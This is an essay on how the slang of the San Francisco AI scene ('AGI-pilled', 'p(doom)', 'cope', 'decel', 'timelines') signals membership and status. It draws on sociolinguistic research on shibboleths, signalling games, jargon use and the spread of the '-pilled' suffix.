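# "AGI-pilled", "p(doom)" and "cope": how the vocabulary of the San Francisco AI scene marks membership and status

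## The San Francisco AI scene and the words it shares

The San Francisco AI scene is a loose set of overlapping circles of people who build, fund, study or write about artificial intelligence. Most of them live in the Bay Area, and others take part online. They include staff of AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, startup founders, investors, safety researchers, and many bloggers and podcasters. These people share an informal vocabulary. Someone who is "AGI-pilled" is convinced that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is coming soon and matters more than almost anything else. A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. "Cope" is a comforting belief that someone holds to avoid a hard truth, and people also use the word as a retort to accuse someone of holding such a belief. A listener may also learn something about the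 speaker from the choice of word, such as which circles they move in. Linguists call this social meaning.

### Who takes part, and where they talk

A post on the economics blog Noahpinion describes part of the scene as clustered around Hayes Valley, Alamo Square and the Lower Haight, where tech workers live in "hacker houses", share workspaces, and find jobs and investors among people they already know. Across the bay, Berkeley has the group houses and dinner parties of the rationalist community, the network around the forum LessWrong. Its members have argued about the dangers of superhuman AI since the late 2000s and like to state their beliefs as probabilities.

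Conferences mix these crowds. At The Curve, one such conference, the average age was in the mid-thirties and many of the most powerful guests were in their late twenties, according to Second Thoughts' *What I Saw Around The Curve*. The mood was friendly, awed and rather worried, and someone there compared it to "snorting pure San Francisco". A striking number of the guests had large newsletter followings. Much of the conversation is therefore public, on X, on LessWrong, in newsletters and on podcasts, and people who have never lived in California can pick up the words. Some of it is about how people in the scene talk. In *The AI Anxietification of San Francisco*, an episode of the podcast Members of Technical Staff, the hosts recommend hobbies and time offline as a remedy for AI anxiety and "doom and crazyposting".

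In her 2025 guide to the scene's slang, *are you high-agency or an NPC?* (jasmi.news), the journalist Jasmine Sun recounts overhearing a steam-room debate about buying AI chips. A year later, in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, a report for Fortune, Oreskovic (2026) described humanoid robots fighting in a former mattress showroom on Van Ness Avenue and a café selling a "Coretado" co-branded with the computing company CoreWeave. He also observes that people in the dotcom years gambled on whether a business would work but broadly agreed about how the world worked. Now the open questions include what intelligence and consciousness are, and the people who build the models admit that they do not fully understand them. That uncertainty would give people a reason to want a quick way to find out what a stranger believes.

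Most San Franciscans are not part of the AI scene. Angélica Castro, a community health worker in the city, told KQED that AI "feels like a whole separate world", and she encounters it mainly on billboards. WYSU's *Do you understand this billboard?* (2026) explains that some of these billboards are obscure on purpose, because the companies behind them want only a small audience to understand them. The distance is also political. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), the blogger wennerberg describes asking at a book talk why San Francisco's campaigners against AI extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centers, a question that made the audience laugh. *The Chinese Singularity* (2026), an essay by mukundk, treats regional jargon as mostly harmless but makes an exception for San Francisco's, because the whole country is listening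 and does not find it reassuring.

### AGI, timelines and the camps

AGI loosely means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but there is no agreed definition. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the concept to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below and can later agree that they have climbed above it, but no single step takes them into it. He thinks we are already in the mist. A piece in Nature in February 2026 argued that the best current systems should count as AGI, and Ord, who would set the bar higher, accepts that this is now debatable. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be disagreeing partly about what it is.

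A person's "timeline" is their estimate of when AGI will arrive. Short timelines now mean a few years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ord's example of long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. A skeptic in this scene may well expect AGI within their own working life. By older standards, 2045 is not a long timeline. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that "short" once meant ten or twenty years, and "long" meant no sign of AGI within thirty. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

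The newest timelines are shorter again. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

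Forecasts labelled "short" and "long" can overlap a great deal. When Ord wrote about him earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of that group and a leading figure of the short-timelines camp, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at nearly every mental task. His 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median, for a somewhat different threshold, was 2038, with a range of three to a hundred years. Ord complains that people nevertheless "pick winners, affiliate with one side or the other" and gloat when the evidence goes their way.

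The camps disagree about how dangerous AI is as well as when AGI will arrive. Many safety researchers think AI could kill everyone or take control from humanity; their opponents call them "doomers". Accelerationists, some of whom write "e/acc" (for "effective accelerationism") after their names, want AI built faster and call those who would slow or regulate it "decels". Much of the lab workforce fits neither description. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sun said that nearly all the lab researchers she had questioned off the record had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. Most people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years but keep building AI. Skeptics doubt that AGI is near or that current methods lead to it, though many find today's tools useful.

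People in the scene can be doomers even if they have long timelines, or enthusiasts even if they have short timelines and a high p(doom). Jonathan Liu, a founder interviewed by the radio reporter Kaste for *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, hopes superintelligence will bring a utopia without work but also allows that it might kill us all. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

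Sun thinks the tribes of Silicon Valley, despite their quarrels, all believe that technology drives history, that brilliant individuals drive technology, and that markets find the best of both. Doomers and decels look like heretics against all three beliefs, she argues, which helps explain why those two names are so hostile.

### A sample of the vocabulary

The website sf-isms is a glossary of San Francisco tech slang that had 90 entries in September 2026 and takes suggestions from the public. Its editors write it to be funny and describe their own sincerity as "indeterminate". The entries are a decent guide to what insiders recognise, but they don't reliably show how often people use a word. The sample below draws on sf-isms and Sun's lexicon, and groups the words by what people mostly use them to do.

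| Job | Word | What people mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | AGI-pilled | Convinced that AGI is coming soon and outweighs almost everything else |
| Belief | feel the AGI | An OpenAI rallying cry, now an exclamation when a model does something startling (sf-isms) |
| Risk | p(doom) | The speaker's probability of an AI catastrophe |
| Risk | permanent underclass | The people whom AGI will leave poor and powerless for good; usually half a joke (jasmi.news) |
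| People | high agency | Given to acting without waiting for permission (sf-isms) |
| People | cracked | Freakishly fast and skilled, of an engineer (sf-isms) |
| People | NPC | "Non-player character": someone who goes through life on a script (jasmi.news) |
| Dismissal | doomer | Someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe |
| Dismissal | decel | Someone who wants AI slowed or regulated |
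| Dismissal | cope | A view that its holder finds comforting and the speaker finds false |
| Dismissal | bearish | A polite way to call something doomed, for private use (sf-isms) |

Some of these words fit more than one group. "Doomer" both names a person and dismisses them. "NPC" describes a dull person, but also one who doesn't expect AGI. Sun's portrait of the type includes Starbucks, Marvel movies and a steady job at a big tech company, along with the line "The NPCs don't know that AGI is coming." People in the scene also clearly pay attention to status signals, since they have coined a word, "anti-signal", for anything that lowers its owner's standing. The examples on sf-isms include a place on the Forbes 30 Under 30 list and an "open to work" badge on LinkedIn.

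Some of the best-known words are missing from the site. The September list has "Claude-pilled", for someone who has rebuilt their working life around Anthropic's coding tool, but not "AGI-pilled", "cope", "decel" or "doomer". Those words may have grown too familiar to be funny, or the editors may care more about startup life than about arguments over AI. "P(doom)" has spread beyond San Francisco. The computer scientists Etzioni and Weld (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, defined it among more than 35 phrases for readers of the Seattle technology site GeekWire. Because it still needs explaining there, the term remains somewhat exclusive, though presumably less so than when only a few hundred people had heard it.

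The words come from three places. Rationalist forums supplied "timelines" and "p(doom)", along with the custom of putting a number on a belief where other people would say "probably". Machine-learning research supplied technical terms that now describe people. An "agent" in that field is a system that pursues a goal in an uncertain environment, which is close to what people praise as "high agency". "Hill climbing", a method of improving a solution by small steps, now also means improving whatever is in front of you without asking whether it is the right thing. Gaming and imageboard slang supplied most of the attitude. "NPC" comes from video games, while "-pilled" and "cope" circulated on anonymous message boards before AI researchers took them up. "Decel", as Sun points out, is insulting because it resembles "incel". A single sentence can draw on all three sources and combine a careful probability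 with an insult.

### Three claims about the words

The idea that this vocabulary sorts people as well as ideas contains three separate claims:

1. The words mark members. Hearing one raises a listener's estimate that the speaker belongs to the scene.
2. The words cast skeptics as naive or in denial.
3. The words make it costly to say that AGI is far off, whether the price is standing, work or friendships.

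A group with words that mark its members often has insults too, but one word need not do both. "Timelines" marks membership without insulting anyone. Someone who says "my timelines are long" sounds at home in the scene even while disagreeing with much of it. People all over the internet use "stop coping" as an insult, about football as readily as about AI, so the retort alone is weak evidence that the speaker belongs to the scene.

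The third claim is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing both that people are penalised for stating long timelines and that the vocabulary adds to the penalty. An insult may do no harm if the target's friends and employers ignore it. People can also be penalised without any special words, as they would be if a lab hired only those with short timelines. The entry for "bearish" on sf-isms has a joke that people are bullish in public and bearish in private. This suggests a local reluctance to voice doubts, but it is only a joke, and it concerns doubts about anything, not just AI timelines.

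Sun calls being a decel or doomer the lowest-status thing a person can be. This doesn't support the third claim, that long timelines are stigmatized, because those names are used for people who fear AI or want it slowed, many of whom expect AGI very soon.

None of the three claims bears on whether AGI is near. Scorn looks much the same whether or not the scornful are right. Astronomers laugh at people who think the earth is flat, and members of doomsday sects pity those who will not repent. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues depends on estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the way people in San Francisco talk doesn't make those estimates any better or worse. If the third claim is true, some doubters are keeping quiet, which gives a newcomer a reason to discount the scene's apparent consensus but no reason to expect AGI earlier or later.

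### What kinds of evidence there are

First-hand accounts are the richest source. Sun's hour-long conversations with lab researchers reveal things people do not post, and she has heard people use the words at parties and conferences. But her subjects spoke off the record, so nobody else can check what they said or how she chose them, and a writer on subcultures has some incentive to prefer colourful subjects.

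Public posts and interviews can be checked, but their tone is hard to judge. Sun says that talk of the permanent underclass is mostly joking but also expresses real anxiety, and readers often cannot tell which is stronger in a single post. Sincere statements can also come across as unserious. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, wennerberg thought it read like a fun fact.

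Glossaries and satire show which words insiders expect each other to know. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander has written ten comic pieces about Bay Area house parties, most recently *The Foothills Of Bay Area House Party* on Astral Codex Ten. A parody series this long needs readers who recognise what it parodies, though it doesn't record what anyone actually said.

Counts are less common. *Every AI word of 2026, month by month* (Keser, 2026) tallies 19 engineering terms monthly on the programmers' forum Hacker News from January 2023, and adds new software projects on GitHub and talks at two conferences. Mentions of "personal agents" fell from 2,963 in February 2026 to 450 in the last month counted, and "tokenmaxxing" fell from 142 in June to 25. Engineering vocabulary evidently changes fast, so a word that identifies an insider in spring may be stale by autumn. But "AGI-pilled", "p(doom)"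 and "cope" are not on Keser's list, and even a count that included them would only show how often people write them. To learn what listeners conclude about a speaker, a researcher would have to give one group an opinion phrased with the slang and another group the same opinion without it, then compare their judgments.

Linguists and psychologists have spent decades studying how people judge a speaker by accent, dialect and choice of words. Their research can help explain the AI scene's vocabulary, though most of it covers groups with no connection to AI.

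## How a word comes to mark membership and status

### Jargon, slang, shibboleths and anti-languages

Jargon is the specialised vocabulary of a trade, which people in the trade use mainly to be exact or brief. AI engineers, for example, use "inference" to mean running a finished model to get answers from it, as opposed to training it, and no everyday word means the same thing. Slang is less formal and, according to EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Jargon (language)*, circulates more widely than professional terms. "Cracked", for a very good engineer, is slang. "Brilliant" means nearly the same thing, so someone who says "cracked" is mostly conveying an attitude, and perhaps some familiarity with people who talk that way.

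Whether a word sounds like slang depends on what the listener takes to be normal. Agha (2015) points out in *Tropes of Slang* that people judge slang against a standard they learned from schools and similar institutions. The more widely people share that standard, the more natural the judgment feels. In a hacker house where everyone says "cracked", the word may not stand out.

A shibboleth is a word or pronunciation that gives outsiders away. In the Book of Judges, the men of Gilead hold the crossings of the Jordan after a battle and make each man who wants to pass say the Hebrew word "shibboleth". Men of the defeated tribe of Ephraim say "sibboleth", and the Gileadites kill them. The word's meaning is irrelevant to the test. Any jargon or slang can become a shibboleth if outsiders reliably get it wrong or don't know it.

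An anti-language is a more extreme case. *Anti-Languages* (Halliday, 1976) uses the term for the speech of an "anti-society", a group that lives inside a larger society as a conscious alternative to it. Halliday's cases were the vagabonds of Elizabethan England, the Calcutta underworld and the inmates of Polish prisons. Such groups keep the ordinary grammar but replace the words central to their activities, such as those for crimes, victims, police and punishments. They also invent far more words than they need. Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who recorded the Calcutta language, found 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police".

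Mallik asked 400 criminals and others on the edge of the law why they used the language. Of the 385 who replied, 158 said secrecy and 132 said something like expressive force. Halliday accepted both answers but doubted that either explained why the language existed. He was more impressed by the sociologist Adam Podgórecki's report on prisons in Poland. Prisoners there divided themselves into "people" and "suckers", with further ranks inside each group, and had their own language, called grypserka. An inmate could sink to being a sucker by breaking the rules of a verbal contest, selling the language to the police, or "maliciously refusing to learn" it. Halliday concluded that the inmates used grypserka to maintain an alternative social order in which they could have some standing.

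The San Francisco AI scene is hardly an anti-society, since its members run some of the world's most valuable companies and governments court them. But Halliday also drew on the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann, who thought people maintain a shared picture of the world mainly through casual talk that takes it for granted. That seems to apply here. "What are your timelines?" is a friendly question that presupposes AGI is coming and leaves open only when. Someone who thinks the concept of AGI is confused has to interrupt the conversation to say so.

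### How a form picks up social meanings

Most linguists who study social meaning think the same word or pronunciation can suggest different things about a speaker. In "Variation and the Indexical Field" (2008), Penelope Eckert discusses the fully pronounced "t" in American English, such as a crisp final consonant in "right". Listeners may hear it as educated, polite, prissy or annoyed. Researchers have found it among self-described nerds, Orthodox Jews and gay men, who use it for different effects. Eckert calls the range of related meanings an indexical field. The meaning a listener picks up depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what else the speaker is doing.

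Slang should work much the same way. "High agency" is praise when an investor says it about a founder. It sounds boastful when the founder says it about himself, and a journalist who uses it may be making fun of both. So a list that pairs each word with one signal would mislead, even if every entry were right on average.

People can also mark who they are by avoiding a word. Mary Bucholtz's "Why Be Normal?" (1999) describes a group of girls she studied in the 1990s at a high school in the San Francisco Bay Area, who thought of themselves as nerds. The girls valued intelligence over coolness, pronounced words carefully, preferred formal vocabulary and avoided the slang that their popular classmates used. They knew the slang well enough to joke about it. When the talk turned to "blood" as slang for a friend, one member of the group spelled the word out and explained that it was the stuff in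 your veins. Bucholtz distinguishes positive identity practices, by which people show what they are, from negative ones, by which they distance themselves from what they are not.

A listener who assumes that people who avoid a term don't understand it will sometimes be wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said he dislikes the term "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", and people don't take this as a sign that he is new to the subject. Avoiding a fashionable word may even be easier for someone whose membership is secure, though a skeptic might avoid it because they reject the idea behind it.

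Before a word can mark membership or status, people must notice that certain forms of speech go together and belong to a certain kind of person. Agha calls this process enregisterment. "The Social Life of Cultural Value" (2003) traces how a prestigious accent of southern England became recognised throughout Britain as the voice of educated people. Pronouncing dictionaries described the accent, handbooks taught it, novelists used odd spellings for the speech of lower-class characters, and cheap magazines carried the same lessons to a mass readership. Many more people learned to recognise the accent than to speak it.

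The AI scene has very quickly acquired similar texts of its own. Jasmine Sun's lexicon, the sf-isms glossary and Scott Alexander's party stories all link words to a recognisable type of person, so readers outside San Francisco can learn about the type without meeting one. These writers are partly recording how people talk and partly teaching readers to talk that way.

Sarah Thornton's *Club Cultures* (1995) adds an account of status within a group. Thornton studied British dance clubs around 1990 and adapted the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term "cultural capital", which he had applied to taste and education. Clubbers gained "subcultural capital" from having the right records and the right haircut and from being in the know. They defined themselves against a "mostly imagined" mainstream, with stock characters called Sharon and Tracy who danced around their handbags. Current slang was part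 of this capital, but clubbers had to use it without overdoing it, because little was worse than visibly trying too hard. Thornton also found that media coverage helped create the subculture, although clubbers liked to think the media arrived later and ruined it.

### What a listener learns from hearing a word

A word marks membership to the degree that members use it more than other people do. Suppose that 100 people are at a party and 20 of them are AI insiders. Among the insiders, 60% use a certain word, which makes 12 people. Among the 80 outsiders, 5% use it, which makes 4. A guest overhears a stranger using the word. There are 16 people it could be, and 12 of them are insiders, so the chance that the stranger is an insider has gone from 20% to 75%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

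(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.16 = 75%

The numbers are invented, but with any numbers, the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of use, here 60 to 5, or twelve to one. If only 6% of insiders and 0.5% of outsiders used the word, hearing it would be just as informative, though the guest would rarely hear it. How much the guest learns also depends on how many of the people around are insiders. On a city street where one person in a hundred is an insider, hearing the word would raise the chance that the speaker is one to only about 11%. At a conference where most people are insiders, the guest would learn little from the word, because the speaker was probably an insider anyway.

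Now suppose the word appears in newsletters and on billboards, and 40% of the outsiders pick it up.

| Situation | Insiders who use the word | Outsiders who use it | Chance that a user is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party, word still new | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 75% |
| Party, word has spread | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 27% |
| Conference, word still new | 48 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 98% |

At the party, the word has lost nearly all its value as a marker because outsiders now use it too, although the insiders talk exactly as they did before. Outsiders have a reason to copy the word, since being taken for an insider can help them find a job or an investor. This incentive is stronger when a word is a more reliable sign of membership.

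Once outsiders have learned a word, insiders who want to recognise each other can coin a new one or listen for something harder to copy, such as whether the speaker knows the argument the word came from. Someone can learn the word from a glossary in a minute but won't have much to say about it afterwards. Using several of these words is better evidence of membership than using one, but the gain is smaller than it seems, because someone who reads a glossary learns them all at once.

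This is one reason slang changes so quickly. People also get bored, and showing off with words is fun; Halliday saw verbal competition behind much of the Calcutta vocabulary. Keser's monthly counts of engineering terms on Hacker News show how quickly a word can fade, but not whether it wore out as a marker or the product it named went out of fashion. Some words survive the loss of their marking power because people need them, which makes "timelines" more likely to last than "cracked". AI researchers would probably keep saying "timelines" even if the whole country did, because they have no better word for something they discuss every day.

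### Speakers who choose their words

In the party example, the speaker reveals a clue unintentionally. Speakers also choose words based on what they expect listeners to conclude. The linguist Heather Burnett models this choice formally as a "social meaning game" in *Signalling Games, Sociolinguistic Variation, and the Construction of Style* (2019). In this type of signalling game, one player sends a message and another interprets it using Bayes' rule.

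Her main example is the choice between "working" and "workin'". In a simple version, a speaker is either competent or incompetent and either friendly or aloof, which gives four personae. Listeners associate "-ing" with competence and aloofness, and "-in'" with friendliness and incompetence. A form fits any persona that has at least one of its associated traits. "Working" therefore rules out only the friendly but incompetent persona, and "workin'" rules out only the competent but aloof one.

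A politician might want to seem both competent and friendly. His audience suspects that he is competent but aloof, and gives that persona a probability of 40% and each of the other three 20% (these figures are also invented). If he says "working", the audience rules out the friendly but incompetent persona, and the probability of the one he wants rises to 20/80, or 25%. If he says "workin'", the audience rules out the competent but aloof persona, and the probability rises to 20/60, or 33%, so he should drop his g's. If the audience instead suspects that he is friendly but incompetent, he should pronounce them. Burnett assumes that speakers favour the more effective form but don't always choose it, which allows for the way real people mix the two. One of her cases is Barack Obama, who used "-in'" 72% of the time at a White House barbecue and 3% of the time in a convention speech.

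Someone in the AI scene faces the same kind of choice. A policy researcher might say "cracked" among engineers, to show that she isn't just a lawyer, and avoid it in a Senate office. Her vocabulary then reflects her audience as much as herself. The model makes speakers look more calculating than they often are. People pick up words from colleagues without noticing, and a listener who reads a strategy into every "cracked" will often be wrong. Listeners' inferences also depend on their ideologies, meaning how they divide up the social world. Someone who has never heard of accelerationists, for example, can't take a speaker for one. *A Formal Semantics for Social Meaning*, the opening chapter of a later book by Burnett, introduces the book's framework, which makes room for such ideologies.

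Paul Smaldino's work on covert signalling helps explain why people would want a signal that most listeners miss. An overt signal of identity reaches everyone, so it attracts similar people but may repel the rest. A covert signal reaches only some of the similar people, but dissimilar people don't notice it and so take no offence. According to *Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling* (2015), covert signals should prevail where making enemies is both likely and harmful. Someone who can't choose their colleagues therefore has more reason to hint than someone who can choose their company.

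The paper also describes "semi-covert" signals, where people realise that they don't match but don't care. This description fits San Francisco's obscure AI billboards fairly well, since most drivers can tell that the message is meant for somebody else and don't mind. An insult such as "decel" is much more overt. Its target will notice, so it makes sense mainly for a speaker who doesn't need the target's goodwill or whose friends will enjoy the remark.

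### Newcomers and veterans

The best-known evidence on how members take up a group's words comes from two beer review sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer. In *No Country for Old Members* (2013), Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues followed the sites' users from each person's first post to their last. The collections published by Stanford's network-analysis group, SNAP, contain about 1.6 million reviews by 33,000 BeerAdvocate users and 2.9 million by 40,000 RateBeer users, and each covers more than ten years.

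The researchers built a statistical model of how the community was writing at a given time and measured how surprising each user's posts were by that standard. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) describes two phases in the results. Members first moved towards the community's language, then stopped adapting while it kept changing. One of the changes was in how reviewers referred to a beer's smell, which some called "aroma" and others "S". A linguist's summary, *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, puts the turning point about a third of the way through a person's time on the site, whether that time was one year or ten. People who were going to leave early also stopped adapting early, so the researchers could use someone's first posts to help predict how long they would stay.

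If the AI scene worked like this, a person who had mastered all of this month's slang would probably be fairly new, and a veteran would sound slightly out of date. But Tan and Lee (2015), in *All Who Wander*, studied people who post in many communities and didn't find that they later drifted from a community's language. When the measure included common content words, these users kept getting closer to the community's language, and the ones who were about to leave imitated it better than those who stayed. This counts against treating fluency as a sign of commitment. These users may also be the better comparison for San Francisco, where the same person might go to both lab parties and LessWrong meetups.

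Newcomers drive changes in language in some communities but not in others. After Instagram banned some hashtags used by people who promote eating disorders, the community altered the spellings. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) found that newcomers drove these changes while longer-standing members returned to standard spellings. *The Status Gradient of Trends in Social Media* (2016) found that members of a Reddit gaming community used trending words most when they first joined, but that usage over a member's time followed a different pattern in other communities. *The Road to Success* (2018) tracked about 8,000 new terms in 20 Reddit communities and found that well-connected, central members tended to introduce the terms, while members of close-knit clusters spread them. On a breast cancer forum that Dong Nguyen and Carolyn Rosé studied, long-time members used the most forum-specific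 jargon.

Part of the disagreement may come from counting different kinds of words. People learn established abbreviations over time and remember them, so veterans will know more of them. The people who pay the most attention now will know the newest slang best, and they may well be recent arrivals. The researchers also worked with public text and could not see what readers thought of the people who wrote it.

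*Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) reports that on several Reddit forums, posts written in a style closer to the community's own tended to be better received, while closeness in topic made no such difference. Fitting in might earn approval, or experienced members might write better posts and also happen to sound like members.

### Low status and the use of jargon

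Membership and status are easy to confuse because one word can affect both. A status marker changes a listener's estimate of the speaker's standing in the group, and a word that marks someone as a member can still lower their standing.

Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky (2020) provide the most direct evidence on rank. They ran nine studies to test whether low status leads people to use more jargon. Two examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, according to Columbia Business School, where Brown and Galinsky worked. Students at lower-ranked universities used more complex language and more acronyms in their titles. Because universities of different rank differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran experiments in which they could assign status themselves.

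Warren (2020), in *People use jargon to make up for their low standing*, describes an experiment with MBA students who believed they were competing to pitch a start-up. Each student chose between a plain description and one full of phrases such as "first mover advantage". Some were made to feel low-status by being told that their rivals were recent graduates who had already founded companies. Others thought they were competing against undergraduates. In the first group, 41% chose the jargon version, compared with 29% in the second. The twelve-point difference is substantial, but most students in both groups still preferred plain English.

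In another study, people chatted online in pairs, with one of each pair playing a researcher at a conference. The researcher's notes gave both technical terms and their everyday meanings, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and walking on two legs. Participants playing a researcher who taught at a small community college and was looked down on by others in the field used more of the technical terms than those playing a respected Ivy League academic. In a further experiment, people chose between titles for a talk. Those in the low-status role thought more about how the audience would judge them, and this seemed to explain their choice of title.

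A person can also have low status in one respect and high status in another. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) examined the titles of academic conference posters and found that the rank of an author's institution and the author's rank among the co-authors each separately predicted jargon use. By analogy, a new hire at a famous AI lab might feel secure at a party and insecure in a meeting, and talk differently in each.

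Warren notes that the 2020 experiments don't settle whether jargon persuades anyone. Brown's later work suggests that it does, but only up to a point. Heavy jargon could make a speaker seem more competent but less warm, and it hurt low-status speakers the most, because listeners felt they were trying to seem higher in status than they were. He also reports that people are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status speaker uses them. Newcomers, who have the strongest motive to use insider words, would then get the least credit for them.

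A word might mark someone as a member and as low in status at the same time. Suppose that 10 of the 20 insiders at the party are veterans and 10 are newcomers, and that four of the veterans and eight of the newcomers use the word, for the same total of 12 as before. For a guest who knows nothing about the speaker, the word is still good evidence that the speaker is an insider. But for a guest who already knows that the speaker works in AI, hearing the word lowers the chance that the speaker is a veteran from one in two to one in three, because only 4 of the 12 insiders who use it are veterans. The word may therefore impress an outsider but lead a veteran to conclude that the speaker is probably a newcomer.

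Whether any particular San Francisco word works like this would have to be tested. Brown and colleagues studied formal vocabulary that people associate with expertise, but much of the AI scene's slang is casual or crude. Someone anxious to look competent might use "inference-time compute" and avoid "cracked", or might equally choose the slang, since the scene prizes confidence and irreverence.

### Testing what listeners hear

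The matched-guise experiment, which Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced in Montreal in 1960, tests how listeners judge a way of speaking. They recorded bilingual people reading the same passage in English and in French, then played the recordings to students as if each had a different speaker. The students rated every voice for traits such as intelligence, height and kindness. Since the speaker and the message were the same, any difference in the ratings had to come from the language. English-speaking students rated the English versions more favourably on many traits. So did the French-speaking students, who in some respects rated the French versions even lower than the English speakers did. A survey that asked Montrealers directly what they thought of French speakers might well have missed this.

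A written version would suit the AI scene. One group of readers could see a forecaster write "My timelines are long, with a median of 2045", and another group could see "I don't expect this before about 2045". Two more groups would see the same two styles with a date of 2028. Readers would then estimate how likely the writer is to work in AI, how senior they are and how good their judgment is. Comparing the four groups could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the forecast. Readers might rate the writer lower for a distant date however it is phrased, or insider phrasing might reduce that penalty. Running the study with both lab employees and the general public would show whether a word that impresses outsiders also impresses colleagues.

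Some words would be hard to test in this way because they have no neutral synonym. "Mistaken", for example, leaves out the accusation about motives in "cope", so a difference in ratings could come from the accusation as easily as from the slang. Experimenters would need several paraphrases, and would probably still disagree about whether they were equivalent.

Even a clear result would only describe the first impressions of people who know they are in a study. A hiring manager who has worked with someone for six months has better information than a pronoun or a piece of slang, and may hardly notice either. The existing studies of beer sites and MBA students give good reason to expect that newcomers to the AI scene will copy its words, that some will overdo it, and that veterans will notice. But they don't show how large these effects are in San Francisco, or whether anyone loses or misses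 out on a job as a result. Experiments on how listeners judge a sentence also can't detect people who keep an unpopular view to themselves.

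## "AGI-pilled": a word for conversion

The word "AGI-pilled" describes what someone believes about AGI and hints that they were converted to that belief, as if they had taken a pill that changed how they see the world. People in the AI scene use it to praise, to tease and sometimes to insult. Much of that range comes from the suffix "-pilled", which had a long and mostly unpleasant history before anyone applied it to AI.

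### From the red pill to "-pilled"

In The Matrix (1999), a rebel called Morpheus offers the hero, Neo, two pills. If Neo takes the blue one, he will wake up in bed and go on believing whatever he likes. If he takes the red one, he will see the truth and can't go back. He takes the red pill and learns that the world he knew is a simulation run by intelligent machines. A reader of the linguistics blog Language Log, commenting on the post *Pilled-maxxing*, pointed out that the hero of Total Recall (1990) also faces a red pill that stands for a return to reality, but the later slang took its pair of colours from The Matrix.

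In *A new pill for every ill*, the linguist Ewelina Prażmo (2025) traces how users of Reddit and 4chan borrowed the two pills around 2013 and 2014. The metaphor became established on r/TheRedPill, a forum that Reddit later banned, where taking the red pill meant accepting that society favours women and that feminism has deceived men. The forum was part of the "manosphere", a loose network of websites and groups that includes men's-rights activists, pickup artists and incels, or "involuntary celibates". Redpilled men still believed in self-improvement and dating tricks, but incels added a black pill for those who had concluded that nothing would help.

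Prażmo collected new "-pill" words by hand between January 2022 and December 2023, from manosphere sites and some mainstream ones. The first part of the word was often a colour, an animal or a body part, but many words fit none of these groups. A man who takes the "heightpill" decides that women reject him because he is short. The "breadpill" is a conversion to anarchism, and its meaning isn't clear from the parts of the word because it is named after Peter Kropotkin's book The Conquest of Bread.

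She uses these examples to reconstruct how "red pill" became something like a suffix. It started as an adjective and a noun. Speakers turned it into a verb, "to redpill someone", then replaced "red" with other colours, and later with nouns of almost any kind. By then they had a template, "X-pill", that they could fill without copying any particular earlier word. Linguists call the creation of such a template constructionalization. Here it took less than three decades, while comparable changes have often taken centuries.

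The meanings spread in a similar way. Each new use resembled an older one, but uses at opposite ends of the chain may have nothing in common. The black pill is a grim doctrine about men and women, whereas someone who is "Rory Gilmore–pilled" wants to behave like the heroine of Gilmore Girls. Prażmo takes that example from a 2021 Atlantic article by Kaitlyn Tiffany, which is also the basis for much of her claim that people outside the manosphere mostly use the suffix ironically, to announce a new enthusiasm while keeping some distance from it. Prażmo looked for variety and didn't count how often people used each form, so her data can't show what share of uses are jokes. But Tiffany's article shows that the joking use was common by 2021, so someone could have coined "AGI-pilled" without ever having visited an incel forum.

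Other incel word-parts have also spread. Prażmo's *Affixmaxxing or the emergence of new derivational affixes in online discourse* (2024) describes "-maxx" (to improve something as far as possible, as in "looksmaxxing"), "-mog" (to outdo another man) and "-cel" (a type of incel). The AI scene borrowed "-maxx" for "tokenmaxxing". Prażmo classes the incel words as cryptic in-group slang, a category she takes from the linguist Elisa Mattiello, but many of them now belong in Mattiello's separate category for journalists' wordplay. RealClearBooks' *Everyone Speaks Incel Now* (2026), an excerpt from a WIRED article, opens with the magazine The Cut declaring a lifestyle trend of "friction-maxxing", which means putting up with small inconveniences on purpose.

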